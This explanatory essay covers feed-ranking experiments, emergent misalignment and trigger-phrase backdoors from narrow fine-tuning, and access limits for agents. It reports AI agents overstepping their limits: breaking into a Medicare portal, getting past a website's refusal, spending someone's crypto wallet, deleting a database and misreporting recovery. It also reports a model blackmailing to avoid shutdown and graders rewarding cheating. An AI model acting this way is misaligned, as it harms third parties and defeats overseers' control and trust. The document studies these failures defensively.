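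William Brady and colleagues later ran an experiment with more control over the ranking. They built their own feeds on Bluesky, a social network with an open design, and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with a feed that put the newest posts first.

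*Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research which found that the ranking on X, formerly Twitter, favours posts that conflict with a user's values. The researchers suspect that this happens because users reply to argue. A disgusted reply raises a post's score as much as a friendly one, so people may be promoting these posts by objecting to them.

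Facebook's internal documents describe a similar effect after the 2018 change. According to Nieman Lab (2021), a 2019 report found that the new system had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because Americans may also have had more to argue about by 2019.

The results from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are more mixed. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with the company to give a large group of consenting users feeds with the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, as critics of ranking would expect, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Meta's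 ranking had apparently limited some of the material that critics blame it for spreading.

These studies leave little doubt that ranking changes what people see. Whether it promotes or suppresses a particular kind of post depends on the platform and its ranking weights.

### What people come to think

In the Meta experiment, three months of a different feed had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or on *affective polarization* (dislike of the other party's supporters). In related experiments on Meta's platforms, removing reshared posts or showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on polarization. These results are probably the best evidence against the claim that feeds change people's politics.

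However, these experiments tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed they already use. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching both to and from a ranked feed, with 4,965 American users of X over about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the approximately 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who were switched to X's ranking moved toward conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, about 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

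Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on the other participants. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who saw posts by conservative activists in the ranked feed began to follow those accounts and kept following them after leaving it. If so, the Meta experiments may have come too late to detect a change. But people who had chosen the unranked feed may also differ from everyone else in ways the survey did not measure. Switching in either direction left party identification and affective polarization unchanged.

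A more targeted change did affect polarization. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users who installed a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes down the feed for some users and showed extra posts of this kind to others.

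After a week, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06. Posts also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but that effect was gone by the final survey. The experiment shows that a ranking can change how people feel about the other party, but it did not measure how much X's own ranking had already changed those feelings.

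The longest of these experiments found a similar but smaller effect. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' rankings with five alternatives, such as promoting posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

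Feeds can influence people, but the measured effects are small. The Bluesky experiment also found that users of the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party, even though their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

### Whether changing people pays

Some evidence suggests that hostile posts hold people's attention. Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* describes a field experiment that hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on those platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts were also less toxic, so what they saw affected how they behaved.

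Other experiments found weaker effects or none. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In the six-month experiment, the alternative rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. A less divisive feed therefore does not necessarily reduce active use, at least on X.

These experiments concern whether hostile posts get more engagement. Russell's argument requires that changing a person makes them click more than they otherwise would have. A company could test this by randomly keeping some users on an unranked feed for a year, then checking whether its model predicts their behavior less accurately than that of users on the ranked feed. None of these experiments made that comparison, so the claim that feeds make people more predictable remains untested.

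The weight on comments explains the angrier feeds more simply than manipulation does. In the example of the three posts, a weight of 15 on comments moves the argument about the school up the feed the same day, with no change in anyone's tastes. This is a much more ordinary failure, and engineers can correct it once they know which weight is responsible.

### Finding a better target

Changing the hospital score's target fixed much of its problem, and the obvious replacement for engagement is what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-ranking about twenty tweets for each person according to which ones that person said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side was about as common as before.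 A platform might do better because it could choose from far more than twenty tweets.

The alternatives that Stray and colleagues tested also had a drawback, since users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The most encouraging result comes from Bluesky, where Brady's team also tried a feed that gave less prominence to extreme and very prolific posters. This feed reduced toxic content, and after the election its users enjoyed the platform more than users of the engagement feed did.

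None of these partial repairs needed a full value specification. But a hospital can at least agree that its programme is for sick people, whereas a platform's users want different things from it, and sometimes they want to read attacks on their opponents.

### What the companies could have known

From 2017, Facebook's ranking gave emoji reactions, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could open "the door to more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", according to the part of the article reprinted in Machine Learning Times. A colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

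In an article that Canal Meio reposted, a Facebook spokesperson said the company had tested various versions of the 2018 system before launch and done significant research. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*, it did so because users disliked seeing those reactions, not because of the harm to society.

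The company could have learned beforehand how new weights would change what people saw. It only had to test them on a small group and count the angry posts. Effects on attitudes are harder to detect because they are small and can take weeks to appear. But academics detected them with a few thousand participants and no help from X, so a platform with its own data could have done so more easily.

The effects of ranking on people who write posts are the hardest to test. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that posters learn from the ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. An ordinary test that compares two groups of users misses this because both groups read posts by the same politicians and journalists, who adapt to the ranking that most people have. A company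 could instead introduce new ranking weights in one country and compare it with similar countries, but that would be an experiment on a whole country's politics.

Showing a user an enraging post they never wanted to see is an omitted harm. It can occur in a single feed, and weighting the ranking differently might have prevented it. The change in what people write and the shift in opinion on X are aggregate effects. The shift in opinion built up over weeks of rankings that each had very little effect.

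The shift in opinion was less clearly a harm. People often change their minds because of something they read, and some of those whose opinions shifted would probably say that they had learned something. X could measure such a shift without any theory of values, but whether to prevent it is a political judgement that the engineers who set the weights have no special authority to make.

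## Training a general model for one narrow job

A hospital risk score or a feed's ranking software can't do anything outside its task, however badly its makers train it. Companies that want software to answer customers, summarise contracts or write code rarely build anything so limited. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers who want a model for one domain typically take a general model and train it further on that domain.

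A general language model used for one narrow job can keep abilities that the job doesn't require, such as writing poetry. In January 2024, a customer of the British parcel company DPD was looking for a missing parcel and got no useful help from its support chatbot, so he began asking it for other things. It swore at him and wrote a poem about how bad DPD was. The company blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

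### What fine-tuning changes

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first set them by *pre-training*, in which the model practises predicting the next word across an enormous collection of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from the job, such as 6,000 customer questions that each come with a good reply. The training program checks how probable the model considers each reply and adjusts the weights to make it more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is the average loss:

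$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a customer's question, $y_i$ is the reply the company wants, $N$ is the number of examples, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that reply. An example adds 0.69 to the sum if this probability is 0.5, but only 0.11 if it is 0.9.

The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model answers questions in the training set. If all 6,000 examples are about parcels, a model that answers them well gets the same loss whether or not it can write poems, and whether or not it would advise someone to rob a bank. Fine-tuning therefore puts little pressure on the model to lose abilities that the job doesn't use.

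Training a general model for one narrow job can change how it behaves elsewhere, because the same weights produce all its answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) connects this to "catastrophic forgetting", in which later training overwrites what a model learned earlier, possibly including its safety training. It cites 2023 research that found that even fine-tuning on harmless replies can make a model somewhat less safe.

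### Insecure code and advice to rob a bank

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with replies that contained security holes and did not mention them. They then asked the model about subjects other than code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. Betley's team called this effect *emergent misalignment*. The rate was around 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open Chinese model. In the version of the research that *Nature* later published, the rate reached 50 per cent in some cases.

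The most informative control kept the insecure code but had users say they needed it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly harmful, so insecure code alone cannot explain why the original model did. The difference lies in what the reply suggests about its writer. A teacher who demonstrates a security hole on request is being helpful, so the reply doesn't suggest the bad intent of a programmer who hides one in a customer's software.

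In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers only when the phrase was present. A company that bought this model and tested it without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the main result and extended it to bad advice. They used GPT-4o to write questions in eight domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question they generated a correct reply, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 test questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

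Every set of wrong advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while the correct advice did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice, and subtle errors are also the ones a company is most likely to miss when it checks its training data.

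Wang and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by trial and error, rewarding it for inaccurate answers instead of showing it bad replies to copy. The model still became misaligned on unrelated questions. Because a reward is only a number and conveys far less than thousands of written examples, they infer that training probably activates something the model already contains.

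### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model trained on bad car advice can reduce its loss in at least two ways. It might learn to give bad advice only about cars, or to answer as the kind of person who gives bad advice. Both solutions fit the training examples equally well and differ only on other subjects. According to work that Zhang and colleagues cite, the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one, so training tends to reach it first.

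Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for signs of this. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after training on wrong answers. They then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's answers changed, and identified the ten that most affected misalignment.

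The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

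This suggests an explanation. During pre-training, a model reads about all kinds of people and learns to imitate them. Training on bad car advice makes it more likely to imitate someone unpleasant, and such people behave badly in many other ways. The explanation also fits the computer security class, because a helpful teacher could have written those replies.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose weights anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers in a well-behaved model to as much as 62 per cent. They could also bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. To trace the features' origins, they searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for related text and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

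Zhang and colleagues warn that "personas" may describe a high-level correlation rather than a mechanism. The experiments that strengthen and weaken features largely address this concern, because they change the model's behaviour directly. But "toxic persona" is still the researchers' name for a pattern of activity, and forgetting may also explain some of the harm.

A deployer may not be able to predict everything about a fine-tuned model from the data it used for fine-tuning, because the model's earlier training can also affect the result. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that ended up with different values after identical alignment fine-tuning, which is training meant to make a model behave as people want. Before the fine-tuning, each model had trained on documents about a different statement of how it should behave. A company that fine-tunes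 someone else's model usually can't inspect that earlier training.

### Whether it happens by accident

Later experiments have reproduced the effect, and it can be large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, finance and sports data. Each model gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its training domain, and between 26.8 and 34.5 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

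However, the harm varies by question. Zhang and colleagues, who mainly tested versions of Qwen, found that average harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 out of 100 depending on the question, so a deployer that tried only a few might miss the problem. In most cases, the better a model had learned its narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. The researchers tried several training schedules, but none taught a model the narrow data without also making it misaligned elsewhere.

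Most of these experiments deliberately used bad data, which an ordinary company would try to avoid. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples to see how much bad data causes broad misalignment. It appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but for code the figure was 75 per cent. A company that overlooked that many errors would have a model that was visibly bad at its job. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5 per cent bad data, although the tests found no misaligned answers at that level. It is unclear whether such a small internal change has any practical effect.

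Cheating is a more realistic cause. Wang and colleagues also trained models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, for example by getting a high score without properly solving the problem. These models did not give misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A company could cause this by rewarding a coding model for passing tests, even with no malicious examples in the training data.

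Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on users' questions from a chemistry forum, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. This result is the most troubling one for an ordinary company, which would sensibly choose such well-rated answers for its training data.

This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's experiments, in which training on correct advice did no harm. One difference is that GPT-4o wrote OpenAI's correct replies, so training on them changed the model's style very little. Forum answers written by humans may disrupt more of a model's earlier training. In OpenAI's tests with ordinary human-written data, models became broadly misaligned only if they had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. For now, the chemistry result is a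 good reason to test a fine-tuned model on unrelated questions, but weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning makes models malicious.

The damage seems easy to repair. Wang and colleagues retrained the model they had trained on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and the researchers considered the one remaining case ambiguous. Retraining on correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

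The repair was incomplete. In a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. But this case is very different from Yudkowsky's burning building, because a few good examples removed most of the harm across many subjects. The deployer only had to know that something was wrong, and nobody had to list those subjects.

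### When good behaviour spreads

If training on bad car advice can make a model behave worse in other areas, training on good examples in one area might make it behave better elsewhere too. Anthropic tested this after finding that its model Claude 4 sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude learned that a company was about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, so it could blackmail him to prevent the shutdown.

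Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect, but the model improved much more when the replies also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision. The researchers then tried conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved across three kinds of test dilemma. A token is a word or part of a word.

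| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| The model resists a similar temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The model resists and discusses its reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

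Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also generalised better. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, while training on close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic had used such copies in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from the tests.

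Certifying a model for one job is difficult because if a deployer finds a fault and trains the model on similar cases, the model may pass the test without improving elsewhere. The test then becomes less useful as a warning of other faults.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time, hardly less than with no additional training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

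The same research gives reasons to be careful about moving a model from one job to another. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary conversation, and the researchers think this did not prepare the model for situations where it could use tools. Adding descriptions of tools to those conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

In one test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test's story had a name other than Claude. Companies often give a general model a new name and personality for their customers. A test about sabotage doesn't show that a shop's renamed assistant would behave worse, but a company could easily check this before launch.

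Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Kutasov and colleagues found that only some training carried over. Their explanation is that a model needs to learn the reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it. But they don't fully understand why some of their methods work better than others, so a deployer would still have to test the trained model.

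Some evidence suggests that more targeted training can carry over too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten problems already had public tests, and a company that puts a model into an unusual job may face a problem that nobody has measured.

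These experiments support a moderate version of the worry about general models. A company can't use a general model's performance at its job to predict how it will behave outside that job, and training for the job can change that behaviour. In this respect, a general model that answers questions about parcels is closer to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's general systems than to Deep Blue, because its safety depends partly on a broad disposition to behave well. The deployer did not create that disposition and can test it only in a sample of situations.

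But the experiments don't show that anyone needs a full value specification. Anthropic's constitution covers far more than a task specification would, but people could still write it, and 3 million tokens of advice based on it helped a lot. The deployer has even less to do. It can ask the model a few hundred questions unrelated to the job before and after fine-tuning, and compare the answers. This would probably have caught most of the emergent misalignment described here, though not in a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger.

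### Making a model that really is narrow

Another solution is to use a model that lacks the other abilities. Michaud and colleagues hope that such models would have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to understand and verify. They studied making them either by training a model only on the job or by cutting down a general model.

Training only on the job can fail if the job builds on simpler skills. Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial puzzle about strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple versions, a small neural network had to determine whether a different set of four positions contained an odd or even number of ones. In the hard version, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together.

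The hard puzzle is easy for a network that has learned the simple puzzles. Suppose three of the sets contain an odd number of 1s and the fourth an even number. Three odd numbers and an even number add up to an odd number, so the answer is "odd". The network only has to combine four answers instead of handling all 16 positions at once.

The researchers trained 40 networks on the simple and hard puzzles together, and 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the hard puzzle alone. If real jobs are like this, a company may have to teach a model many things that the job doesn't seem to need. For example, a model that handles complaints may first have to learn how people describe their problems in general.

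Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle contrived and do not claim that most jobs resemble it. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. Driving software worked without such text for years, although some developers have since added general models. The hospital risk score learned only from insurance records. A narrow model is therefore a realistic choice for some useful jobs, but probably not for those that involve open-ended conversation.

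The second method, *pruning*, removes parts of a trained network. This is hard when skills share neurons, the small units that make up a network, as they often did in the puzzle networks. After the researchers had removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one skill, a little more training often brought back some of a skill they had wanted to remove. How much came back varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

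They got better results by training the network on the wanted skill with an extra penalty before pruning:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains the weights of one neuron. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty, and a neuron whose weights are all zero adds nothing. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by setting all the weights to zero in neurons that the wanted skill doesn't need. With this penalty, the unwanted skill no longer came back in the puzzle networks, however many neurons the researchers removed.

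Language models were more difficult. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model, removing parts of it to specialise it in Python code. Pruning followed by further training was more efficient than training a new small model, whether from scratch or to imitate a larger one. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model had no separate set of neurons for Python.

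Michaud and colleagues also did not test whether the smaller Python model could still do other things, such as write a fraudulent email or give medical advice. Their experiment shows how to make a specialised model cheaper, but it does not show that the model lost its other abilities. They leave open whether a strong narrow model is possible in general. Engineers should be able to extract the few skills they need if a general model is a large collection of separate skills, but they may not be able to if its abilities all come from one underlying process.

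Some researchers therefore try to separate a model's knowledge during pre-training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method from 2026 that keeps "dual-use" knowledge, which can serve both harmless and harmful purposes, in specific modules of a language model. A developer can control what the model knows by switching these modules on or off. A hospital could then use a version without knowledge it doesn't need, but only if the developer had thought to separate that knowledge beforehand.

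For most companies, it is easier to limit what a model can access than what it knows. DPD's chatbot embarrassed the company by writing a poem criticizing it, but the chatbot only had access to a chat window, so it could do little worse. The same model could have done much more damage with permission to issue refunds and open customers' accounts.

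## Agents sent on a bounded task

People who give an agent a small job often narrow its instructions without limiting what it can change. An agent with a one-sentence task may therefore have access to a company's database or a customer's bank card.

### Booking one trip

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book her a return flight from London to Lisbon for under £400. She gives it a payment card with a £5,000 limit, her email account, and a browser in which she is logged in to her usual websites. The agent could then change far more than her travel plans:

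- With the card, it could buy anything up to £5,000, including non-refundable tickets and subscriptions that renew every month.
- With the email account, it could write to her employer in her name, delete messages or accept invitations.
- With the browser, it could submit forms, publish posts and alter her settings on any site where she is logged in.

Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. An agent with access to both a user's mailbox and her browser could therefore get into accounts she never gave it.

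An agent can cause trouble without a bad motive. If the cheapest flight costs £430 and that is over its user's limit, the agent could meet the limit by claiming a student discount she isn't entitled to. She could forbid that in her instructions if she thought of it, but she could also limit what she gives the agent.

| Limit | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A single-use card with a £400 cap | Large losses and repeat charges | A wrong flight for £400 or less, and everything the agent can do without paying |
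| Her confirmation before each payment | Purchases that she can see are wrong | Mistakes that the confirmation screen doesn't show |
| Read-only access to her email | Sent, deleted and altered messages | Private information, including password-reset links |
| Reversible actions only, such as refundable tickets | Being stuck with a wrong booking | Whatever nobody can take back, such as a passport number sent to the wrong company |

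An agent with read-only access to her email can still reset her passwords, because it only has to read the reset link and open it in the browser. To guard against this, she could forward the airline's messages to a separate mailbox and give the agent a browser that has no saved logins and opens only a few airlines' sites. With all these limits in place, the worst likely outcome is a wasted £400 and some leaked personal details. She can work that out without a theory of values or any knowledge of how the model works.

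The limits have drawbacks. Refundable tickets are more expensive, and a £400 cap stops the agent from buying a good flight at £405. Confirmation helps only if she reads what she is confirming, and she will probably stop reading if the agent asks thirty times. People can get even a single question wrong, as when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

Access limits block an action whatever the agent is trying to do. For example, a card with a £400 cap declines a £500 payment. This is a great advantage as long as the agent can't get round the limit. Side-effect penalties, by contrast, act through the agent's own reward, and autonomy levels grade how much an agent may decide alone.

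### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI set many such questions to train its models to find and analyse published information, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The agent's model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

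The agent had difficulty finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a flaw that let it run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It then read internal files and source code and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says the agent was looking for the spending figure throughout.

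This is a clear example of an off-task effect. The question had nothing to do with Services Australia's security, and the agent could affect that security only because it could break into servers and had a connection to one.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". A review by his department, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, also treats the immediate damage as less important than how unprepared the government was.

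OpenAI was slow to find and report the breach. It began searching its old training and evaluation runs only after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message the next afternoon. Albanese told the public on 23 September (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). PM&C judged the timing and method of disclosure inadequate, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

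OpenAI's account of what the agent had reached also changed. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In the statement it published on 28 September, which Gibson quotes, it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. If OpenAI, which held the full records, needed this long to describe one agent's actions correctly, Services Australia could hardly have done so alone.

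The statement also covers three other Australian sites, where it is harder to say whether the agents did anything wrong. In New South Wales, a model's requests to a crime statistics office's public mapping tool returned internal settings and logs as well as statistics. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past the access controls, and what they downloaded was apparently public.

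These cases show that the instruction "use only public information" is ambiguous. It could mean information that the owner chose to publish, or any information that the owner failed to secure. A human researcher who found a stray access key would probably realise that it wasn't meant for visitors, but OpenAI would have to specify that distinction in the agent's task or hope that the model had learned it elsewhere.

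### Wallets, hospital beds and a deleted database

In September 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents, along with six cases. In one, a model was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. It used exposed credentials without permission, still failed to find the figures, and made some up (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The user of a finished product might have noticed only that the answer was wrong. In some of the other cases, agents hid mistakes from the people overseeing them.

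By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes three of the new ones:

- An agent doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website, which OpenAI did not name. The site refused its first request, and the agent found a way past the refusal.
- A model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them.
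- On 26 June, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It used someone else's money from the wallet to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

OpenAI classed the first two as critical. All the cases it added that week dated from June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September.

The best-known earlier case took place in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from Replit to build an application. The agent could write to the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the data. It then told him that he could not restore the records, but he was able to recover them.

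Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was very narrow, but it did not reduce the agent's access. Replit responded by separating the databases that developers experiment on from the ones their customers use. An agent that can reach only the experimental databases can misread an instruction without deleting customers' records. The backup also mattered, because it kept the company's data from being lost permanently.

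He noticed the deletion quickly because the database was his own and he was working with the agent at the time. The Medicare portal belonged to people who did not know the agent existed, and OpenAI was not checking that run closely. When an off-task effect harms a stranger, neither the stranger nor the deployer is well placed to notice it, because the records of what happened are with the deployer rather than the person harmed. An access limit is useful here because it works even if nobody is monitoring the agent.

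### Agents with every account

Personal agents have the widest reach. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act through whatever accounts a user connects, which might include email, a calendar, a bank and a shop. A request can be as small as booking one flight, but the agent keeps its access between requests.

The user of such an agent does part of the deployer's job by deciding what the agent can reach. A company can spend weeks studying what might go wrong with a chatbot on its website. Someone setting up a personal agent probably spends a few minutes, and sees a list of accounts to connect but not what the agent could do with them in combination. Three connected accounts make three pairs, and ten make 45. One problematic pair is a mailbox and another account that it can be used to get into.

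The limits in the Lisbon example would help, but they conflict with the reason to have a personal agent. A person who wants it to deal with whatever comes up can't say in advance which three websites it will need. The makers could instead grant access for a single task and withdraw it afterwards, so that the agent can use the card only while it is buying the ticket. The agent would remain mostly as useful, but this wouldn't prevent mistakes during the purchase.

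### What the agents understood

In these incidents, the agents may not have understood the consequences of their actions. A person who weighed the need for a figure about skin medicines against the consequences of breaking into a foreign government's health agency would have given up on the figure. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent made this comparison.

However, some of the agents had at least recognised a problem. OpenAI can read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which the model reasons before acting. In the hospital-bed case, the question of whether the agent's actions were "ethical" came up several times in this text. In the wallet case, the text included the question of whether the model had permission to spend the money, followed by an argument that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that anyone could have stolen them because the wallet details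 were public. The model would have had no reason to produce this argument if it had no idea that the money might belong to someone.

A chain of thought is imperfect evidence because it may leave out what drove the action. An agent could also know that an action might be forbidden without foreseeing effects such as a government inquiry. Even so, the two cases fit Yudkowsky's 2024 distinction between what a machine can predict and what it wants. A better model of consequences might only have given such agents a better argument for taking the money.

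Training may explain why the agents went ahead. In the hospital-bed case, the automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the break-in. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes on the Hugging Face incident, sees reason to believe that OpenAI's training had rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program that misses the cheating rewards it anyway.

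A simplified example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an agent can't find a figure honestly. If it admits this, it scores 0. If it breaks in and the grader accepts the answer, it scores 1, and if the grader catches it, it loses $c$ points. With a chance $q$ that the grader accepts the answer, the average score for breaking in is

$$q - (1-q)\,c$$

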